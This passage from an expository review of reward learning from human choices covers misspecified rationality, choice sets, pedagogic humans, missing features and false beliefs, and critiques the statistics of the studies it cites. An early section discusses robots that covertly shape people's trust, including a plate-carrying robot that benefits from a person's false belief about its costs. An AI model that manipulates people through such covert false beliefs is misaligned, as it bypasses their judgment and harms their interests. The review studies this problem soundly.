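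Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, measured how this unpredictability affects trust. In a driving simulator, 30 people met a merging car 20 times under each of three controllers. One was predictable and accommodating, one was unpredictable, and one switched between the two. Median agreement that the car could be trusted to behave safely was 5 out of 7 for the predictable car, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. People increasingly refused to let the predictable car in. The switching car limited these refusals about as well as the unpredictable one.

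The study can't show whether people took advantage of the first car because it was predictable or because it gave way. In simulation, a predictably assertive car did no better than the accommodating one, but Mun and colleagues had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever they could confidently predict what the car would do.

### Assistance or manipulation

Losey and Sadigh defend this kind of influence as a remedy for over-assistance. In rehabilitation, a robot that helps too much can leave the patient with little to do. Tsoi and colleagues add that robots influence people whether or not anyone plans it, so modelling the influence explicitly is safer. Designers could then limit how fast a robot may change someone's trust, or penalise it for reducing that person's autonomy, though these safeguards are still only proposals. Tsoi and colleagues admit that any robot able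 to influence people for the better can also do so for the worse.

The objection is that the robot works by giving people false beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. All four are present in the plate-carrying example. The robot earns more if the person overestimates its cost, it plans its actions around that effect, the trusting person doesn't realise this, and they end up with 2 points instead of 4. Covertness matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. The paper notes that one could object even to covert influence that benefits people, because it bypasses their judgment.

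It matters whether the benefit requires the false belief. The plate-carrying robot gains nothing if the person knows its cost function. A rehabilitation robot, however, could tell patients that it will sometimes make the task harder so that they do more of the work. Losey and Sadigh's pendulum study had no condition in which people were told this, so it doesn't show that the robot had to mislead people to get them more involved.

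## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A robot can use its influence for someone's benefit only if it knows what they want. The delivery robot might learn its owner's mud penalty, w, by watching the owner walk around some patches and through others. To turn each walk into evidence with the Boltzmann rule, it needs a value for β and a list of the routes the owner could have taken. It also has to assume that the owner is just walking somewhere, not choosing the route to teach it something. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, even if the robot has the right features and the true weights are among its candidates.

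### Misjudging how reliably people choose

Suppose the owner takes the 2-step detour around a patch, and the robot starts with equal probability on each value of w.

| β the robot assumes | Belief in w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

If the owner's penalty is really 1, the detour was a slip that lost them one point. Someone with β = 1 makes that slip 27% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 allows for this, but a robot that assumes β = 5 nearly rules out w = 1 after a single slip. If the owner walked straight through the next such patch, w = 1 would become as likely as w = 3 again. Until then, the robot would take detours that the owner doesn't want.

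More data may not remove the error completely. If the robot considers every possible value of w and sees only choices about 2-step detours, it will settle on w = 1.8, because someone with β = 5 and w = 1.8 would take the detour 27% of the time. The robot mistakes the owner's carelessness for a belief that the two routes are almost equally good.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) explains why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The probability of a human mistake under the true weights falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, from 0.27 at β = 1 to 0.007 at β = 5 in the example. A high β also makes the robot more confident in whatever weights the mistake suggests. With a low β, the robot learns slowly but doesn't rule out the true weights.

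They also argue that when people make no mistakes, the true weights fit best whatever β the robot assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, and the claim is false for the delivery robot. An owner with w = 3 who never makes mistakes will take the 2-step detour, but w = 5 fits that detour better at every finite β above zero.

The asymmetry did appear in their simulations, which used small grid worlds. Simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or stopped a robot partway. The robot had 1,000 candidate reward functions and received five responses. When people were very noisy, a robot that assumed β = 1 did significantly worse than one that knew the true value. When people were more reliable than the robot assumed, the wrong assumption reduced its performance less.

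In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the learner did worse when β was halved, but a 10% increase in noise made no difference. Halving β turns a comparison that people get right 90% of the time into one that they get right 75% of the time. Some of this loss would occur even if the robot knew the new β, since noisier answers contain less information. With little data, it may help to underestimate β on purpose. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of four true values of β against the same four assumed values. When demonstrations were scarce, the robot did best if it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than they were.

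### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A robot could instead estimate β, but choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also describes this problem in competitive games. To separate the two, the robot needs some choices in which it knows the stakes. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proposes asking people to choose between options that come with known payments.

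Ghosal and colleagues tell people which reward function to pursue. They collect five responses for each of four reward functions, then find the β that makes those responses most probable. In their simulations, a robot that used the fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true β.

They fit β separately for each kind of feedback, because some kinds are harder to give than others. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. With a β of 0.1, people pick an option that is 1 point better than the alternative only 52% of the time, and with a β of 10, they almost always pick it. A robot that assumes β = 1 throughout will ask for too many demonstrations and too few comparisons. In this simulation, using the right β was particularly important when the robot chose what to ask. In another, where the robot overestimated every β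 and demonstrations were the most reliable, using the right β mattered more when it interpreted the answers.

Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when people are equally noisy at both. A demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, and a very noisy demonstrator will often pick one that gives little information about the weights. In a comparison, the robot can pick two options that differ in a useful way. Demonstrations were more informative only when people were fairly reliable.

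Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the data from the other four. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be, and people outside a study may find it hard to pursue a reward function that isn't their own.

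Fitting β can also partly compensate for mistakes that aren't random. It helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the most intense moments of an experience, but not with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for optimists varied more from one reward function to another, so a value fitted to one was less likely to suit the next.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set a separate β for every comparison. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between possible answers. A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a choice, and that choice then gets

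β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes it. A choice with β close to 0 has almost no effect on the learned reward.

In the main test, the biased answer won three of every four training comparisons. Models trained with a fixed β then gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the adjusted β and 42.4% for the model before this training. No fixed β would be expected to help, because changing β rescales the learned rewards without changing which answer the majority prefers. But the method works only for biases the second model can recognise. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that model detected most reliably, and by at most 1 point for four it detected little better than chance.

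The researchers constructed the biased choices themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on real people's preferences. The method also uses a language model to determine which of those preferences to discount, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

### Options the person never had

The robot often has to guess which options a person had. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines the option set for a correction as every change that would turn the robot's trajectory into another one. People can't make some of these changes and don't think of others.

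*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The delivery robot can make the same mistake. Suppose a locked gate blocks a dry path that would have taken 2 extra steps. The two open routes are equally long, but one crosses a single patch of mud and the other crosses two. The owner takes the route with a single patch. The robot assumes β = 1 and doesn't know about the gate.

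| Routes the robot thinks the owner could take | Belief in w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch or two (correct) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Dry path, one patch or two | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dry path or one patch | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

If the robot assumes the correct options, the choice is mild evidence that the owner dislikes mud. If it adds the dry path, it infers that the owner rejected that path, and comes to favour w = 1. If it also overlooks the route with two patches, the owner seems to have picked the muddiest route available, which moves the robot's belief slightly further in the wrong direction.

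Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by how the options the robot assumes differ from the person's real options, and by whether the person has access to the best option across both sets. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in grid worlds with lava. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so regret is negative when the mistaken robot does better.

| Robot's set compared with the person's | Does the person have the best option? | Average regret |
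|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so at least half of the errors did no harm. A few cases with high regret raised the average to 2.06, and the worst had a regret of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's choice is the lowest-scoring option in the robot's set, so the robot concludes that they want the opposite of what they want.

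The first two averages cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from both sets, and if the robot is as likely to make each error as the reverse error, in which the two sets are swapped. The swap turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. In practice, robots don't make both errors equally often, because IRL usually assumes that people could have demonstrated anything.

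Real errors can also come from how people understand a task. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have scored higher. The person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options when in doubt, because a large set is less likely to leave out something the person could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming too few. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so difficult that even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. A robot that compares this attempt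 with every possible movement will conclude that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

They prove that, if people always choose the best option they have, a robot that overestimates their options can become certain of the wrong reward function. A robot that underestimates their options at worst learns nothing. For example, if the delivery robot thought crossing one patch was the owner's only option, it would keep a probability of one third on each value of w.

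The robot can't just wait for people to show it everything they can do, because people who are trying to do well rarely show their worse options. With β = 5 and two possible kinds of movement, there is at most a 29% chance that someone will demonstrate the worse kind even once in 50 attempts.

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore makes up alternatives that the person could probably have managed. It generates versions of each demonstration that have small random errors, fewer joystick commands, or commands that change less. Most of these spill more coffee than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

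Ten students tested the method on three tasks, including carrying coffee, that the controls made hard to demonstrate. The robot estimated the intended weights more accurately and had lower regret than when it assumed that people could do anything, or when it added only random errors. Participants also rated it significantly higher (p < .01). But the method assumes that people demonstrate a task as well as they can. If a skilled person tilts the cup because they don't mind a few spills, the robot will overestimate how much they care about spilling.

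The two recommendations suit different situations. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, assuming that the person had too many options did no harm on average when they could do the best thing, but caused an average loss of 0.23 when they couldn't. Assuming too few options caused a loss of only 0.04. A robot that helps people with limited control should therefore probably assume too few options, provided that it doesn't also include things they can't do.

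### People who choose in order to teach

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan distinguish two kinds of people. A literal human acts to get the most reward, with some noise. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach the reward function to a literal robot, which assumes that people are literal. A pedagogic robot assumes that people are pedagogic.

Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and the two routes are equally short. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human takes each route half the time, whereas a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When someone takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the human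 is pedagogic, is certain that grass is forbidden, and it is wrong if the human was literal and the grass was allowed. A literal robot observing a pedagogic human is only less certain than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot have the same goal. From best to worst, the pairs rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
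2. Pedagogic human, literal robot
3. Literal human, literal robot
4. Literal human, pedagogic robot

The first pair ranks above the second, and the third above the fourth, because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of human it assumes. The second pair ranks above the third because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well as a literal one when paired with a literal robot. A robot is therefore safer taking a teacher literally than treating ordinary behaviour as teaching.

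They then tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants moved around a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so the robot had eight possible reward functions to choose between. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

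As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were teaching, though this difference was not significant. In theory, the pedagogic robot should do better with teachers, and it did when the teachers were simulated.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the teachers had acted literally. Only 70% of the teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, whereas 90% of the other participants fitted the literal model better. When the researchers simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains part of the gap, but at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have differed from the model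 in ways the researchers didn't identify.

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model didn't solve the problem. A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring the reward function. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring its cause. One of two models makes nine observations four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true causes a lower joint probability (0.125 against 0.148). This happens because the robot's prior is also wrong. The prior gives the two causes equal probability, although one of them produced six of the nine observations, and the less accurate model happens to compensate for that error.

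In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) again finds the literal assumption more robust. Milli and Dragan also suggest that, instead of making robots more pedagogic, designers could help people teach.

### Changing how people choose

A designer can also try to make people fit the robot's model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), people chose between short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. Most methods that learn from such choices assume people prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people may also consider where the vehicle ends up, and prefer the clip that allows the higher final score.

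Suppose the delivery robot is 7 steps from its destination. One clip shows it taking 3 dry steps away, and the other shows it taking 3 steps closer and crossing a patch of mud. An owner with w = 3 who thinks about the final score will prefer the second clip, because the robot can finish with −10 points, compared with −13 after the first. If the robot assumes the owner only adds up the reward within each clip, it will conclude they don't mind mud. With β = 1, its belief in w = 1 rises from 0.33 to 0.83.

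Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the two rules partial return and regret, where regret is the reward lost through the decisions in a clip. They taught all participants how the game scored points, then tried to make some of them follow one rule or the other. In one experiment, participants saw each clip's value under the rule. In another, they learned to work out the value themselves and practised with feedback. In a third, only the question changed, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

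The table shows how many choices matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What the researchers did | Reward within the clip | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the values | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to another game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
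| Changed the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the values requires knowing the reward function, so this method could not help a robot that still has to learn it. The other two methods are practical, and training had the larger effect. Training failed only when people learned the final-score rule in one game and had to apply it in another. Those participants found it harder to concentrate and were less sure they could work out the score.

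The groups in the last three rows had only nine or ten people each. The significance tests treat each person's roughly 50 choices as independent, so they overstate the evidence. The researchers also replaced many participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the study that changed the question. Less careful people might respond differently.

The robot usually learned a better reward function from people who followed its assumed rule more closely. The exception was when people had learned to add up the reward within each clip in the same game. Most clips had the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward for every step would not have changed which clip scored higher. The robot therefore couldn't learn how large the penalty for each step should be. Its results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached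 the destination early.

Training people to follow a rule may stop them from expressing what they think. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people turn their values into choices without changing the values themselves. But their participants were applying a scoring system that the researchers had given them, so the studies can't show what would happen to people's own values. A passenger who learned to judge a car only by what happens within a clip might stop reporting that it was heading somewhere dangerous. Some participants who learned to add up the reward in the same game probably gave answers they disagreed with, since that group rated its agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the group that learned the final-score rule.

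Designers may still prefer the simpler rule, based on reward within the clip, because it makes learning easier to compute. But in the same-game experiment, that rule matched only 54% of the control group's choices, while the final-score rule matched 69%. Switching the robot's model to the final-score rule would therefore improve the match by 15 percentage points without influencing anyone, while training people to follow the simpler rule improved it by 22.

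## Wrong assumptions about what people value and believe

A robot may model exactly how reliably people choose and which options they have, and still misinterpret their choices because it doesn't represent something they care about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away to keep it at a distance. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Because the push also brings the cup closer to the table, the robot infers that the person wants the cup carried lower, and lowers it for the rest of the movement.

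The mistake comes from the usual rule for learning from a physical correction:

θ_new = θ_old − α (φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)).

The sign is negative because the weights are penalties, and α is the step size. This is the same gradient update as before, except that the features of the robot's planned path replace the expected features. When a push changes a feature in the robot's model, the robot updates that feature's weight, whatever the push was for.

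### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

Someone who wanted the cup lower would push straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways and lowers the cup a little is a wasteful way to get that result, which suggests that the person wanted something else. In a longer version of the work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn the waste into an estimate of the rationality coefficient β for each push:

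β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, measured as forces on the arm's joints, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the dimension of the push (7 for an arm with seven joints), and λ sets how much people mind effort. For example, take k = 7, λ = 1 and a squared effort of 1 for u*. A nearly direct push with a squared effort of 1.2 then gives β̂ = 17.5, and a sideways push with a squared effort of 10 gives β̂ = 0.39.

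Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. Most researchers use it to describe the person, but here a low value is a sign that the robot's features can't explain what the person did. The robot converts β̂ and the observed change in features into a probability p that the features do explain the push, and scales its update accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old − α p (φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)).

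At p = 1 this is the usual rule, and at p = 0 the robot ignores the push.

To learn the conversion, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. They could then treat the robot as either having or lacking the relevant feature. The estimate was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = .002), but the test appears to have counted related measurements as independent, since it had 521 error degrees of freedom from only 12 people.

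### Demonstrations the robot can't explain

A robot that learns from complete demonstrations has more time to compute, so it can keep a probability for every combination of weights and β. This helps if, for example, the delivery robot's owner hates slopes, which the robot doesn't represent. The owner takes 4 extra steps to avoid a muddy hill but walks straight through a flat patch of mud that would take only 2 extra steps to avoid. The first choice makes sense only if the mud penalty, w, is at least 4, and the second only if it is at most 2.

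After seeing each choice three times, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns a probability of 82% to w = 3, a value that explains neither choice. A robot that also considers β = 0.1 and β = 5 assigns 99% to β = 0.1 and 35% to w = 3, barely more than the third it started with.

Bobu and colleagues tested this approach on real demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it moved a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

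| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence in 10 of 12 cases |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear favourite, with low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that they were avoiding the laptop, with high confidence |
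| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the last case, the feature added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration would have lowered the cup to table height immediately. People lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise.

The third case is more serious because the laptop feature explained some people's behaviour well. From the new starting position, these people steered around the laptop as well as their own body. Estimating β would not protect the delivery robot either if, as in the first example of misspecification, all the mud it saw were on hills, because only a flat patch of mud could reveal the mistake. After three 4-step detours, the robot would give w = 5 a probability of 88%, and its most probable β would be 5, the highest value it considers.

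Bobu and colleagues regard accidental fits as their method's biggest limitation. The more reward functions a robot considers, the more likely one of them is to fit any given behaviour by accident. A low β is also ambiguous, because the robot can't tell whether it is missing a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose.

### What the user study found

Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. They saw the arm's faulty path and the path they should teach, in which the cup was either lower or upright. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Regret in this study was the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired one.

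When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower if it estimated β than if it trusted every push (p = .001). When it had the feature, regret did not differ measurably between the two methods (p = .999). Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, when the robot estimated β. The paper gives p = .0046 for this result, but the reported F(1,7) = 9.15 corresponds to p ≈ .02.

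Participants did not rate the cautious robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because the robot does not learn about angles by ignoring a push about the cup's angle.

### Asking about what is missing

A robot that notices low confidence can stop and ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a related problem, in which the robot has the feature but people don't demonstrate it properly. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at all sorts of distances, though they would like the robot to stay clear of it. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

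P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …).

For each feature, a person's demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ. A person who doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) therefore gives the same demonstrations as one who wasn't paying attention to it (β = 0), and no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two.

One robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations that take those features into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or watching the robot. The robot uses a language model to predict which features matter, so it can still overlook an unusual concern.

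*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further by letting people change the features. The robot alternates between revising its features based on what people tell it and estimating the weights from their demonstrations. The reasoning is that people can name a missing feature directly in words, but can better show how much it matters by demonstrating the task.

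### When a false belief looks like a preference

Even with the right features, a robot can go wrong if the person misunderstands how it or the world works. Suppose the delivery robot's owner picks its routes on a map. The owner's true mud penalty is 1, but they wrongly believe that each patch has a 50% chance of trapping the robot for the equivalent of 4 steps. They therefore expect each patch to subtract 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. To avoid a patch, they will send the robot on a 2-step detour but not a 4-step one, just as someone with a penalty of 3 and no false beliefs would.

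If the robot assumes its owner knows that it never gets stuck, it will learn w = 3. It will then take 2-step detours that each lose the owner a point, and seeing more choices of this kind will make it more confident that w = 3. Estimating β doesn't help, because w = 3 explains the owner's choices perfectly.

The penalty and the belief affect these choices only through their sum. A penalty of 3 with no fear of getting stuck, a penalty of 2 with a 25% risk, and a penalty of 1 with a 50% risk all predict the same routes. To choose between them, the robot needs either a different kind of evidence or an assumption about which beliefs are likely.

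### Learning the belief first

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gets the extra evidence from tasks in which the robot already knows the reward. In the delivery example, the robot could ask the owner to plan routes for a game in which each step and each patch costs 1 point. If the owner plans as though a patch cost 3, the extra 2 points must come from a false belief. The robot can subtract them when it later learns what the owner wants. This works if the owner accepts the game's scoring and holds the same belief in both settings.

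The general method assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule but calculate the long-run value of each action from their own beliefs about how actions change the world (the dynamics). The computer searches for the dynamics that make the observed actions most probable. One task is not enough, because if people always head for the same target, their actions also fit the absurd belief that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They also try restricting the search to beliefs close to the real dynamics, such as the belief that one button does what another button actually does.

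In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the reward from people with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used Reddy and colleagues' estimate of the dynamics. Estimating the reward and the dynamics together worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the dynamics first.

The study with real people tested assistance rather than reward learning. Twelve people played the lunar lander game that the same researchers later used for *Assisted Perception*. The known tasks were landing at each of nine possible sites. Players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The computer then replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

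Nobody can check the estimated beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues treat the success of the assistance as evidence that the estimates were accurate. But the assistance also slowed the lander by 30%, which might make it easier to control whatever the player believes about its physics. The study did not include a version that only slowed the lander.

### Learning the belief and the reward together

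A robot that meets a new user may not know the reward for any task, so Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, use people's ratings to try to estimate both what they value and what they believe. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that stays out of the living room because it would get stuck on the hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for leaving the room dirty, even though staying out was sensible.

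Their method, GeReL, assumes that people work out what they would expect the robot to do, given their own reward function and their beliefs about the robot, and then rate how well its behaviour matches. If the person would expect the robot's n actions with probabilities π₁ to πₙ, the predicted rating is

highest rating × (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n).

On a scale that goes up to 5, two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would get a rating of 5 × √0.16 = 2. GeReL searches for a joint distribution over reward weights and beliefs that accounts for the ratings. It can't compute that distribution exactly, so it adjusts a simpler one until the two are close.

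Gong and Zhang first simulated a person who thought a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. The table gives the distance between the learned and true rewards, so lower is better.

| Method | What it assumes about the person's beliefs | Distance from the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Estimates them | 12.2 |
| An older joint method, adapted to ratings | Estimates them | 16.4 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Correct | 23.3 |
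| GeReL with beliefs held fixed | Correct | 26.7 |

The two methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of what the person wanted. Someone who presses "down" because they think it will send the robot up to a reward will seem to be avoiding the reward.

The researchers then asked people online to rate a robot that fetched coffee in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid and the other a wheeled robot, with 12 valid responses in each. Before watching, the humanoid group thought a spill was more likely than the wheeled-robot group did (3.58 against 2.92 out of 5, p = .047) and cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = .027). From the ratings, GeReL correctly inferred that the humanoid group cared more about wetness, but the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct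 inferred the opposite.

This is encouraging, but the test is a single comparison between two small groups, and random guessing would get the direction of the difference right half the time. Also, the participants' beliefs were false only because the researchers had decided that the humanoid would spill less, which nobody could have known from its appearance.

### Why the two are hard to separate

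GeReL has the same ambiguity as the delivery example. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of reward and belief may fit the same ratings, and that learning the beliefs as well as the reward makes this worse. The combination their method selects depends partly on the shapes and starting points they chose for the distributions, so a poor choice could lead to the wrong one.

A proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann is often cited as a reason for pessimism. It implies that an observer who knows neither what people want nor how they turn their wants into actions can't work out both from behaviour alone. Gong and Zhang reply that their robot does know how people plan and lacks only the rewards and beliefs that go into the plan. Their reply is fair, since a fixed planning rule excludes many explanations, such as someone wanting the opposite of what they seem to want and being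 perfectly bad at getting it. But even though the delivery robot's owner plans flawlessly, the robot still can't tell a dislike of mud from a fear of getting stuck.

### Testing whether beliefs change feedback

These methods are worth using only if false beliefs affect the feedback people give. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this with a randomised trial of 211 people, mostly undergraduates at one university. Participants helped plan a route for an elf, Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into any holes. They never saw Elfie move, so nothing that happened in the game could change their beliefs.

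Half of the participants saw grassy maps and half saw icy ones. Each then read a randomly chosen message, which said either that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe, or that the ground was extremely slippery and the edges were dangerous. The goal stayed the same. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along an edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles to make Elfie stop and replan. Shaheen and colleagues scored each response by whether it was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

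The analysis splits the message's effect into a part that goes through the rated risk of slipping and a part that doesn't. All figures are in standard deviations.

| | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe message on rated risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in feedback that goes through rated risk (95% interval) | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Remaining change in feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

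The last two rows add up to a large effect, with the message moving feedback by about one standard deviation. Rated risk accounts for a little over half of this effect on grass and a third on ice. The rest could reflect beliefs that a single five-point question didn't capture. It could also come from people doing what they thought was expected of them, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground and not telling anyone which route to take.

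They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. If that holds up, a designer can't avoid the problem by, for instance, replacing comparisons with corrections. But a non-significant difference does not show that the effects are equal.

The trial gives good evidence that telling people something different about the dynamics changes their feedback, because the researchers assigned the messages at random. They did not randomise beliefs, so the evidence that the messages worked by changing what people believed is weaker. They also did not train a robot on the feedback, so the size of the resulting reward error is unknown. The messages were blunt, and most real misunderstandings are subtler.

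Shaheen and colleagues argue that watching the robot may not correct people's beliefs, because a cautious person may never let it try what they doubt it can do. For example, an owner who always sends the delivery robot around the mud will not find out that it can cross.

### What people think the robot can do

People who compare examples of a robot's behaviour may misjudge how well it will perform after training, just as the teachers in an earlier section misjudged what a robot had already learned. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If a person prefers it because they expect perfect driving, an imperfect car may learn to take that road and drive off the cliff.

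Suppose a plank over a ditch saves the delivery robot 6 steps, worth 1 point each, but the robot loses 20 points if it falls. The plank is worth using only if the robot falls less than 30% of the time. An owner who expects perfect balance will prefer the plank. If the trained robot falls 40% of the time, it loses an average of 2 points per crossing by following that preference.

Dandekar and colleagues' preference model builds this expectation into the Boltzmann rule. For each of the two clips being compared, the rule uses the total advantage of the clip's actions instead of its reward, with later actions counting less. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the person thinks the robot would normally do in that situation, assuming the robot then behaves as the person expects. If the person expects perfect behaviour, the model becomes the final-score rule that Hatgis-Kessell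 and colleagues studied.

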